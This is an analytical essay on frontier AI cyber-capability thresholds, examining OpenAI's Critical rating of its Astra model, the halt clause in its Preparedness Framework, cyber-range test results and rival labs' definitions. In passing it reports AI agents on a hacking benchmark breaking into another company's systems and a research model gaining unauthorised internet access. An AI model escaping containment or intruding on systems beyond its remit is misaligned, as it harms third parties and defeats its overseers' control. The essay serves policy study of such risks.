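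The word "many" is the main difficulty. OpenAI wrote that its experts ran "several" tests on hardened software "including" a browser and an operating system, but it reported results only for those two, which is not many. The 86 FrontierCyber successes don't settle the matter, because Astra could have broken far fewer than 86 distinct products with zero-days. One phone can provide several challenges with different objectives, and some challenges use older software with known flaws.

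OpenAI could reply that the definition describes what a model *can* do, so testers don't have to see it break many systems. Two successes in two tries are consistent, at the usual confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 22 per cent. If the world has a thousand hardened systems of this kind, a model with that success rate could still break about 220 of them, which is many by ordinary standards. This argument assumes that the two targets were typical. Experts have probably searched major browsers and operating systems for flaws more thoroughly than almost any other software, so if anything the targets were harder than average.

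The argument may be weaker for obscure software, because models learn a great deal about famous software from public code, bug reports and research, and Astra had memorised some of V8's old flaws. It might do worse on an obscure power station controller, even one with poorer defences. The SRE-Bench score makes this less likely, since the programs were private and Astra solved nearly all the challenges. Irregular also found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws "across a range of targets", which supports the claim of breadth but not the claim about hardening.

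The designation also depends on what "critical systems" means. OpenAI evidently counts a browser and an operating system as critical because so many people depend on them. In planning its safeguards, it considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar break-in to the international financial system. Its expert tests are directly relevant to the first. It published no test against an industrial or financial system, so a reader who takes "critical" to mean power stations and banks would find the designation unproven.

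OpenAI was probably right that Astra meets the exploit criterion, but it reached that view by extrapolating from a few hard targets. It never reported the most direct test, which would be to try the model on several dozen hardened systems and count how many it broke. Such a trial would be expensive and would leave OpenAI holding working exploits for several dozen important products. OpenAI is less likely to have exaggerated its verdict because a Critical rating required stronger safeguards and had already delayed Astra's release. OpenAI said that Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a hacking benchmark broke into another company's systems, so the rating doesn't depend on that incident.

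### A hardened network with nobody watching

In September there was much less evidence for the operations limb. OpenAI's own tests all concerned finding, understanding or exploiting flaws in software. The best evidence came from Irregular, which had Astra attempt ten multi-stage attacks. Astra completed nine at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had completed before. But a complicated scenario doesn't necessarily involve a hardened target or require a strategy that defenders haven't seen.

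AISI provided stronger evidence on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far and one of a series it built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Last Ones, the range Sol had beaten seven times in ten, represents a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers modelled likely threats, put the network through a security design review, and did not plant a route in for attackers.

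GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, while Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run to an unrelated fault in the test equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

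Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. This reliability matters for the operations limb because a single success could have been due to lucky timing. The result doesn't show how the models would perform on other networks.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9 concluded that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. That is correct, but it concerns risk to the public. The threshold measures capability, so testing without safeguards is the right way to find out whether a model meets it.

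The other two conditions are relevant to the definition. The extra access weakens the evidence for "end-to-end" capability, since an attacker would normally have to gain that access first. It doesn't explain the whole result, because Sol failed every attempt, but it might have removed a step at which Astra would sometimes have failed.

It is less clear whether an unmonitored network can count as "hardened". OpenAI decided in November 2025 that its own undefended range did not, and by that standard Zero Energy qualifies only if its automatic controls could do the job of the missing security team. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) called the network hardened, and it plainly was compared with The Last Ones. Under OpenAI's framework, it is at least "reasonably hardened", which is the standard for High.

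Active defenders might have made a large difference. On Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, Astra succeeded about half the time, no better than Sol, although every other skill Irregular measured had improved. A model that triggers an alarm in half its attempts can still take over a network if nobody responds to alarms. Against a team that does respond, it might get only one chance, unless it works faster than the team can react.

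The evidence for a "novel" strategy is better than it was in September. AISI had planted no route, so the models had to find paths that the network's designers didn't know about, and AISI said both models had done original security research. This research could be enough if one new flaw makes an operation novel, but not if the whole strategy must be new to defenders.

AISI said that its result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is fair support from outside the company, but it couldn't have been among OpenAI's reasons in September, and it concerns the criterion that OpenAI's plain-language explanation had left out. The evidence for each criterion also has a weakness. Astra's exploits beat strong defences on very few targets, and although its operations were highly reliable, nobody was defending the network it attacked. A model has to meet only one criterion to be Critical,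 but partial success on both isn't enough. OpenAI's case still depends mainly on the browser and the operating system.

Defenders had reason to act before any of this was settled. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI also expects to test other companies' models. If it first corrected the set-up error and put a security team on duty, the results would show much more clearly whether a model can carry out attacks on hardened targets.

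## What reaching Critical required of OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for the company to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, at least temporarily. Astra was the first model this applied to.

### The halt clause

Next to its definition of Critical cyber capability, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It wrote almost the same instruction for biological and chemical capability and for AI self-improvement, its other two categories.

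OpenAI didn't define "further development". Read literally, the phrase covers even the training that makes a model safer, so the company would be left with a dangerous model that it wasn't allowed to improve. To meet the "specified" condition, OpenAI only has to work out what protection would be adequate. The clause doesn't require it to publish the answer or to have the protection running, but a separate rule in the framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

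The clause was necessary because OpenAI had no Critical standard in April 2025. The framework's appendix describes safeguards and security controls for High models, including strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits, but contains nothing equivalent for Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, and promised to review it at least once a year.

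### From 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused only the internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, although the framework uses the word "halt".

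OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new, more secure environments. It attributed the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident in July, so it is unclear how much the Critical threshold contributed.

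| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pauses activities that don't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Some training continues; largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new verdict | Restarts a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Meets Critical; safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
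| 3 September | First Critical model | Releases the model, with limits on advanced cyber functions |

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The public therefore never saw a period when OpenAI considered a model Critical but not yet safe enough to release.

OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to users of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work. It trained the general version more strongly to refuse harmful requests and applied a stricter boundary to accounts it considered risky. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

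### Whether OpenAI published a Critical standard

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full Critical standard before it released Astra. The 1 September post came closest, with a short passage on the safeguards that a model with Astra's cyber capability needs during development and before release.

The passage sets two requirements. First, safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. These two uses closely match the two parts of the Critical definition. Second, the model must be very well aligned, and OpenAI must be able to detect and contain any seriously harmful action the model takes unprompted.

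OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment for internal as well as external use. In February it had argued that a model rated High in cyber needed them internally only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It set no such condition in September, although a model that meets either part of the Critical definition can do a great deal without direction.

Both requirements are aims rather than standards, because they don't specify how well a safeguard has to work. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't explain whether it counts as robust. Nor did it give a figure in the post that Astra had to reach, either for refusals or for all the safeguards together. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, someone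 who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the risk could be much lower.

OpenAI was more specific about security. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" requirements for isolating research work from the internet and other internal systems, and for continuously testing those barriers. It applied the strictest level to Astra. This could reasonably count as specifying security controls, although OpenAI published them only in outline.

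The safeguards were also the same kinds that the 2025 framework lists for High, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach. Astra's were stronger, so the Critical standard seems to differ from the High one in degree. OpenAI didn't publish how much stronger they had to be.

### Whether OpenAI honoured the clause

OpenAI's best defence is that it had already specified its standard when the halt clause took effect, so the clause didn't require a halt. The clause applies to a model that meets the Critical definition, and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra met it until 1 September. By then the company had written new security requirements, restarted the large training run under them and decided what the safeguards had to achieve.

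The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal one would satisfy it. OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of the details private, since a complete description of its security would help attackers.

OpenAI can also appeal to the purpose of the clause, which was presumably to prevent it from developing a Critical model behind protections meant for a High one. The Astra work that continued in August had to meet stricter controls. The company also delayed the model and added new monitoring, which it estimated increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent. A complete halt would have stopped useful safety work as well.

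The argument from timing is the weakest of these. Astra already had its abilities before OpenAI finished assessing them on 1 September. If the halt begins only with a formal finding, the company can postpone it by taking longer over the assessment, and can have a standard ready for the day it announces the result. OpenAI's framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models "forecasted to reach" Critical. Since February, the company had treated models as High when it couldn't rule out that they were. By the same principle, the halt clause took effect on 7 August.

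From that date, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. Some Astra training was running on 18 August, when the company was still implementing its new security requirements. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it published its account of what the safeguards had to do. OpenAI may have settled the standard internally much earlier, but no public document shows this.

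OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but in September it was still using the April 2025 definition, which is another problem for its defence. It didn't break a promise, because it had described the update only as an expectation. But a revised framework would have been the obvious place for a Critical standard that readers could have compared with Astra's safeguards.

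On the published evidence, OpenAI largely respected the purpose of the clause but probably not its wording. In practice, it replaced "halt further development" with a rule that work could continue only under strict enough controls. That may be the better rule, because it lets safety research continue. But OpenAI adopted it after the original had become difficult to comply with, which is when a commitment to stop is supposed to constrain a company.

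OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This containment failure led to a broader halt than reaching the Critical threshold had.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to publish. It is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document's upper cyber tiers are nearly the same as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

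The governance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. It has three tiers for cyber offence.

| Cyber tier | Nearest Preparedness Framework level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None since April 2025 | Covers help no better than public resources, and material help with live operations using known methods |
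| 2 | High | Adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| 3 | Critical | Almost none in the definition, but adds examples |

Tier 1 partly restores the lower end of the scale that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. However, it covers both a model that repeats public information and one that gives real help to intruders during an attack.

The addition to Tier 2 specifies who benefits, which the definition of High doesn't. It covers small organisations, such as a five-member ransomware gang, rather than an intelligence agency with thousands of staff. The distinction makes little difference for a model that automates attacks cheaply, since a gang can use it as easily as an agency can. It could matter for a model that needs $5 million of computing for each operation, which might remove a bottleneck for the agency, and so be High, without giving the gang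 any uplift.

The Tier 2 examples also cover the skills OpenAI had been testing since 2025. They include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones, and enough consistency to "scale damage or avoid discovery". OpenAI had previously tested for consistency but had not made it part of its threshold. It calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but the cyber tiers contain no numbers.

The two documents differ most in what a threshold triggers. OpenAI attached no halt to Tier 3 and no fixed list of safeguards to any cyber tier. It considers the tier when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it won't deploy a model if that risk is too high. This process applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. Tier 3 therefore had limited relevance to Astra in August, before release,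 when the halt clause mattered most.

### One wording in a voluntary and a legal document

Because the definitions are nearly identical, OpenAI in effect placed Astra in Tier 3 when it declared the model Critical. A verdict under a voluntary policy now also affects how the company manages a risk that the law covers. This could make OpenAI more careful about its verdicts, and reluctant to say that a model "meets" a threshold when it can say only that it cannot rule this out. The governance framework already describes that precaution.

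The shared wording doesn't bring the halt clause into the governance framework, which OpenAI now designates as its framework under California's law. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law in February, the dispute was about a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone making a similar complaint about Astra would have to address the new designation. Critics could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices, but that argument is less direct than quoting a broken rule from the governance framework itself.

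The shared wording also fits badly with the governance framework's much lower harm floor of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. For example, a model might help experienced criminals shut down a payments company at a cost of $3 billion, using known methods and with people directing every step. That loss is three times the floor but less than 2 per cent of the $200 billion or more that counts as severe under the Preparedness Framework. The model's help fits Tier 1, the lowest tier, so the tier would not indicate a problem and OpenAI would have to catch the risk in its general review.

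Regulators may also influence what the shared terms mean. If an official in California or Brussels decided that an unmonitored network could be "hardened", OpenAI would find it awkward to define the word more strictly in its own policy. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. When companies reuse their own thresholds in legal documents, those choices can also influence the companies' voluntary policies.

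Separate wording would avoid some of these problems. But if OpenAI revised Critical and did not revise Tier 3, a model could meet one definition but not the other, and the company would have to explain which one the public should rely on.

### The rewrite announced on 18 August

OpenAI may soon face that choice. In its August post, it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate, and planned to involve outside organisations. The Next Web called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI didn't promise new definitions of High or Critical, though reflecting what future models can do could require them.

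Accounts differ on what happened to the team that worked on the framework. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced that account to the Financial Times and added OpenAI's response that the team still exists.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. The company published initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

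A rule requiring a safety argument before every frontier run could continue would make the halt clause much less important. At present, OpenAI has to stop only if it decides that a model is Critical, so much depends on words such as "many" and "hardened". Under the rule, the company would have to justify continuing even with a model that nobody thought was Critical. The cyber definitions would still help determine how strong the argument had to be.

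OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current practice in more detail, covering research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one of these stages to the next, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on alignment and classifiers once people are using the model for ordinary work. If the evidence falls short of its requirements, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release.

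These reviews fill part of the gap in the 2025 framework, which had no safeguards designed for Critical models in development. The document's headings cover the three stages and incident handling, but none concerns capability thresholds. As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework or new cyber definitions. The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force, with its halt clause and an appendix that describes safeguards only for High.

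## The same capabilities measured against each definition

OpenAI's verdict on Astra, Google DeepMind's verdicts on its Gemini models and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview involved different models as well as different wording. Applying every definition to the same capabilities isolates the effect of the wording. Take four hypothetical models, each with only the ability described:

- The small-firms model receives one instruction, breaks into thousands of small companies that have out-of-date software and weak passwords, and demands a ransom from each.
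- The building-blocks model finds unknown flaws in a major browser and turns some of them into parts of an exploit, but never completes a chain. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same.
- The exploit-chain model builds complete, working exploit chains against one current browser and one current operating system without help. This resembles OpenAI's best evidence about Astra.
- The network model receives only a goal and takes over a simulated company network with strong security controls but no defenders on duty. This resembles Astra's result on the Zero Energy range.

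The table gives each verdict and the words that decide it. "Undetermined" means that careful readers of the definition could disagree.

| Definition | Small-firms model | Building-blocks model | Exploit-chain model | Network model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Undetermined: High or lower ("the above tasks") | Undetermined: High or lower ("proofs-of-concept") | High ("all") | Undetermined: High or Critical ("novel") |
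| OpenAI, 2025 | High ("bottlenecks") | Undetermined: High or lower ("and") | Undetermined: High or Critical ("many") | Undetermined: High or Critical ("hardened") |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, autonomy | Reached ("limited") | Not reached ("attacks") | Not reached ("attacks") | Reached ("limited") |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, enablement | Not reached ("sophisticated") | Not reached ("amateur") | Undetermined ("carry out") | Undetermined ("severe") |
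| Google DeepMind, 2026, uplift | Undetermined ("high impact") | Undetermined ("sufficient") | Undetermined ("expected harm") | Undetermined ("expected harm") |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

Twelve of the twenty verdicts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are undetermined. All four verdicts under Google DeepMind's current level are undetermined, because a description of what a model can do isn't enough to establish how much harm people would do with it.

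Anthropic's current policy would require nothing specific to cyber for any of the four. Its 2024 wording listed the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as an example of "Cyber Operations", which the exploit-chain model would have matched. Anthropic would then have had to document the result and consider limiting access.

### Weak targets and unfinished exploits

Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level describes the small-firms model almost exactly. It is the only definition in the table that specifies victims with "limited" security.

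OpenAI's 2023 text doesn't make clear which tasks a High model had to carry out. OpenAI more likely meant the tasks listed at Medium, in which case the small-firms model is High. The model is more clearly High under the 2025 text, because replacing the people who carry out attacks removes a bottleneck to scaling them, even though the firms aren't "reasonably hardened". OpenAI might still not rate such a model High in practice, since by early 2026 it was treating opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse.

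Under Google DeepMind's current level, the answer depends on whether thousands of small attacks can together count as "high impact". The Frontier Model Forum lists a version of this question as unresolved across the industry. Uplift could mean helping many novices who together overwhelm defenders, or helping one attacker carry out a single enormous attack. Developers haven't settled how to define either case.

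The building-blocks model raises the opposite problem, because it works on a strong target but doesn't complete an exploit. Part of an exploit does prove that something is possible. But OpenAI wrote in 2023 that high-value exploits are "easily productionizable", which is hardly true of a collection of parts, so the model probably falls below High. The 2025 text requires both "discovery and exploitation", and the model does only the discovery. OpenAI did assess Sol at High, but Sol could also complete attacks on weakly defended networks, so its rating doesn't show whether a model with browser skills alone would reach High.

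The same model clearly fell short of Google DeepMind's 2024 level, because an amateur couldn't assemble the parts into an attack. The current level doesn't mention amateurs, so the company must also consider professionals who can finish the chain, and decide whether the model's help was "sufficient".

### Whether two exploit chains are Critical

If the exploit-chain model's two successes are a sample of a wider ability, it could probably break many other hardened critical systems, which is enough to make it Critical under the 2025 text. It would still fail against some software, so it would be only High under the 2023 text.

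If the model can break those two products and nothing else, it is High under both texts, since two systems aren't "many".

Astra failed Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Those failures would have been a strong argument for rating it High rather than Critical under the 2023 exploit criterion, but under the 2025 criterion it can still be rated Critical if it succeeds against enough other systems.

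The exploit-chain model would be Critical under both texts if the operations part of the definition were read more loosely. One new zero-day would have to be enough to make a strategy "novel", and taking over a single computer would have to count as a complete attack, which is a very loose reading of "end-to-end".

On the better reading, then, changing "all" to "many" moves a model like Astra from High to Critical, where the halt clause applies.

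Google DeepMind's 2024 levels are more lenient towards the exploit-chain model. The model doesn't reach the autonomy level, because compromising a browser isn't an attack on an organisation. It is unclear whether it reaches the enablement level. An amateur could ask it for the exploit chain, which is one very difficult stage of an attack, but would still have to deliver the chain to a victim and then do something damaging.

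### An unmonitored network

The network model is at least High under OpenAI's 2025 text and probably under the 2023 text. Whether it is Critical depends on "hardened" and "novel". The 2025 revision weakened the case for rating it Critical, the opposite of its effect on the exploit-chain model. In 2023 a network with strong controls but no one monitoring it could plausibly count as hardened, because OpenAI had no weaker term for it. The 2025 text uses "reasonably hardened" at High, which describes such a network rather well.

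News coverage can make the threshold look lower than it is. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* describes the operations limb as a complete attack on a hardened target "from only a high-level instruction", but leaves out the word "novel". A reader who relied on this description would count the network model as Critical once they accepted that the network was hardened.

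Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level is much easier to apply, because a model that can take over a strong network can presumably take over a weak one. The enablement level is harder to apply because, although an amateur could give the model the goal, whether the attack is "severe" depends on who owns the network. Taking over a furniture maker's network might require the same skills as taking over a water company's.

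The two companies' definitions therefore rank the models differently. OpenAI's definitions place the exploit-chain model at least as high as the small-firms model, while Google DeepMind's autonomy level includes the small-firms model but not the exploit-chain model.

### How other developers word the same ideas

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also publish cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum reproduced its members' wording in February 2026, and the differences are considerable.

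| Developer and level | Target | What must be new | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Hardened systems | Zero-day exploits, or the strategy | None for exploits; a goal for operations |
| Google DeepMind, uplift 1 | Not specified | Nothing | Attackers of any skill receive help |
| Anthropic, "Cyber Operations" (removed in 2026) | Not specified | Nothing, though zero-day chains are an example | The model may help or act alone |
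| Amazon | Not specified | High-value vulnerabilities | A moderately skilled person uses the model |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | A large company network following best practice | Nothing | None |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Current, popular software following best practice | Zero-day vulnerabilities | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Hardened targets, or any with "major vulnerabilities" | The strategy, if the user is an expert | A low-skilled person or a well-resourced expert uses the model |

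Meta's wording settles two of the cases that OpenAI's leaves open. The network model meets Cyber 1 if the network is large enough to count as "corporate-scale", because Meta's example requires software updates and multi-factor authentication but not defenders. The exploit-chain model meets Cyber 2 if its exploits are "reliable" and it produces them before defenders find and fix the flaws. Meta doesn't require exploits for "many" systems.

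Microsoft's definition differs most from OpenAI's. The building-blocks model could be Critical under Microsoft's definition and below High under OpenAI's. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it enables well-resourced experts to develop and execute "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets". An expert team might do that with the building-blocks model by finishing the chains itself and using them in an original attack.

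### What each phrase does

The variants of "hardened" form only a rough scale, from "limited security posture" through "reasonably hardened" to "hardened". "Well-defended", which OpenAI used in December 2025, has no fixed place on it. Companies also rank the same security measure differently. Meta's example of best practice includes multi-factor authentication, while Google DeepMind listed it in 2024 under "status quo", the lowest of its levels for protecting its own models.

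The novelty of an exploit is much easier to check than the novelty of a strategy. Testers can ask the software's maintainers whether they knew about the flaw. For a strategy, testers would need to know what attackers have tried, including attacks that victims never noticed or never disclosed. A strategy can also be novel without any new exploit, if it combines known flaws in a way no defender had considered.

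An "end-to-end" test measures execution when the model starts with a detailed plan, and also measures judgement, which OpenAI thought was Sol's weakest area, when the model starts with only a goal. Developers could make the rest of the term more precise by using a standard list of attack stages. Google DeepMind (2025) described a testing framework that covers every phase of an attack, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends established lists such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

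A list of stages would also show what simulated networks leave out, such as social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. OpenAI includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed" in its separate definition of long-range autonomy, but a simulated network with no employees can't test this. The network model might succeed in that simulation and still fail against a company whose only weak point is its staff.

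"Many" is hard to test because it has no number attached. The "majority" that thezvi proposed in place of "all" would have been stricter than "many" but testable. If testers chose 40 projects at random and a model broke 26 of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it could break more than half overall.

Read strictly, the exploit criterion for Critical excludes a model that needs even a little help, because it requires the model to work "without human intervention". Suppose a model does three months of exploit research but gets stuck once, and an expert spends ten minutes putting it back on track. That model would not meet the criterion, although it saved the expert nearly all the work. Developers could avoid this by setting a limit on human time instead of requiring none.

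Uplift thresholds handle that case better because they measure what a person and a model achieve together, but the result depends on who the person is. Amazon specifies someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security, so testers at least know whom to recruit. Google DeepMind's current level covers everyone, so no single group of volunteers would be enough to test it.

### Published comparisons

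The Frontier Model Forum sees an "emerging consensus" around its two kinds of threshold, uplift for non-experts and autonomous attacks. The companies do worry about both, but they don't agree on how well defended the target must be. A model that carries out whole attacks on small firms by itself is still far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Comparisons also differ on what counts as a threshold. The Forum included Anthropic's "Cyber Operations" wording in its table of members' thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a campaigning non-profit's assessment of AI companies, described Anthropic's cyber work in July 2025 as "Tracked in RSP, but no formal threshold". The institute was right, because Anthropic's wording required investigation but no particular safeguards. The institute also credited Anthropic with a high level of detail, listing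 58 capture-the-flag challenges in five subjects, 39 more from a public benchmark, and three network ranges. Anthropic therefore had many test results but no written threshold to compare them with.

Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that a Google DeepMind model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but had not reached level 1 for either cyber uplift or cyber autonomy. Google DeepMind had removed the autonomy level from its framework two months earlier. The autonomy finding was presumably correct under the earlier version, but that level no longer applied to later models.

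### Proposals for common thresholds

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with UK government guidance. It proposed that a government body or the Frontier Model Forum develop standard risk thresholds, with separate ones for cyber misuse and biological misuse.

The researchers also wanted companies to state the extra risk from AI as an absolute figure, such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 instead compared the danger from AI with the danger from everything else. The researchers objected that the risk without AI changes over time and that studies disagree about its size, so a company could choose the estimate that suited it.

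The researchers started from the risk that governments and other industries tolerate. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, maximum tolerances in one survey ranged from one event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The researchers tentatively suggested a figure in that range for ASL-4 and one a hundred times lower for ASL-3, both measured before safeguards.

A limit of one disaster in 10,000 years would be very hard to apply to hacking. Suppose attackers use a model for 50 attempts a year on hospitals and water systems. To stay within the limit, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a disaster. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1.5 million realistic attempts without a disaster. A developer would have to rely on expert estimates instead, which would bring back the subjectivity the limit was meant to reduce.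 Counting deaths also misses attacks that do enormous economic damage but kill nobody.

Google DeepMind's current level is closer to this proposal than OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording is, because it concerns extra expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. It lacks only the number that would let outsiders check a verdict.

The Frontier Model Forum's proposals are more modest. It suggests that companies agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean. It also suggests that developers use the computing power spent on training to identify which models to examine, then compare each of those with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. A shared reference model would make results from different companies easier to compare, but developers would still have to decide whether the reference model itself was dangerous.

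Companies could also start from a common template. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, and released it into the public domain. But METR left some sections as placeholders and said the framework wasn't necessarily its ideal. Companies that started from it could still end up with very different cyber thresholds.

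The frameworks create a practical need for shared terms. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards when it decides whether a release adds much risk. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical doesn't answer that question, because OpenAI tests whether a model can beat many hardened systems, while Google DeepMind tests whether it adds severe expected harm. Google DeepMind would have to assess Astra itself, probably with less access than OpenAI had. Google DeepMind also believes its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", which requires some agreement on which models need them.

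### Objections to a common line

The Frontier Model Forum points out that security changes constantly, and that a capability that is advanced today may later be routine defensive practice. A common definition of "hardened" written in 2023 would by now describe many ordinary networks, and a committee of competitors would probably revise it more slowly than one company could. This is a good argument against a permanent list of required defences, but a weaker one against a dated list, which the committee could replace every year while keeping the old one for comparison.

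A shared threshold could also spread one company's omission to all of them. If every developer had adopted only the exploit part of OpenAI's 2023 definition of High, none would have covered the small-firms model. Adopting only Google DeepMind's autonomy level would have left out the exploit-chain model. Different definitions give the public some protection against a mistake in any one of them, but only for models from companies whose definitions cover the danger.

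Even with the same wording, assessors could reach different verdicts. OpenAI alone has described a well-defended target in several ways, and its experts and Irregular disagreed about whether Astra could beat one. An industry body might also reach agreement by choosing words vague enough for every member to accept.

Developers could agree more easily on how to describe a test than on a shared threshold. For each result, they could report whether the target was fully updated, whether anyone was monitoring it, how many different products the model broke, what access it started with, and how much human help it received. An outsider could then apply both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds to the same result. This would settle most arguments about what "hardened" and "many" covered in a particular case, but verdicts under Google DeepMind's current level would remain open to dispute because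 they also depend on expected harm.
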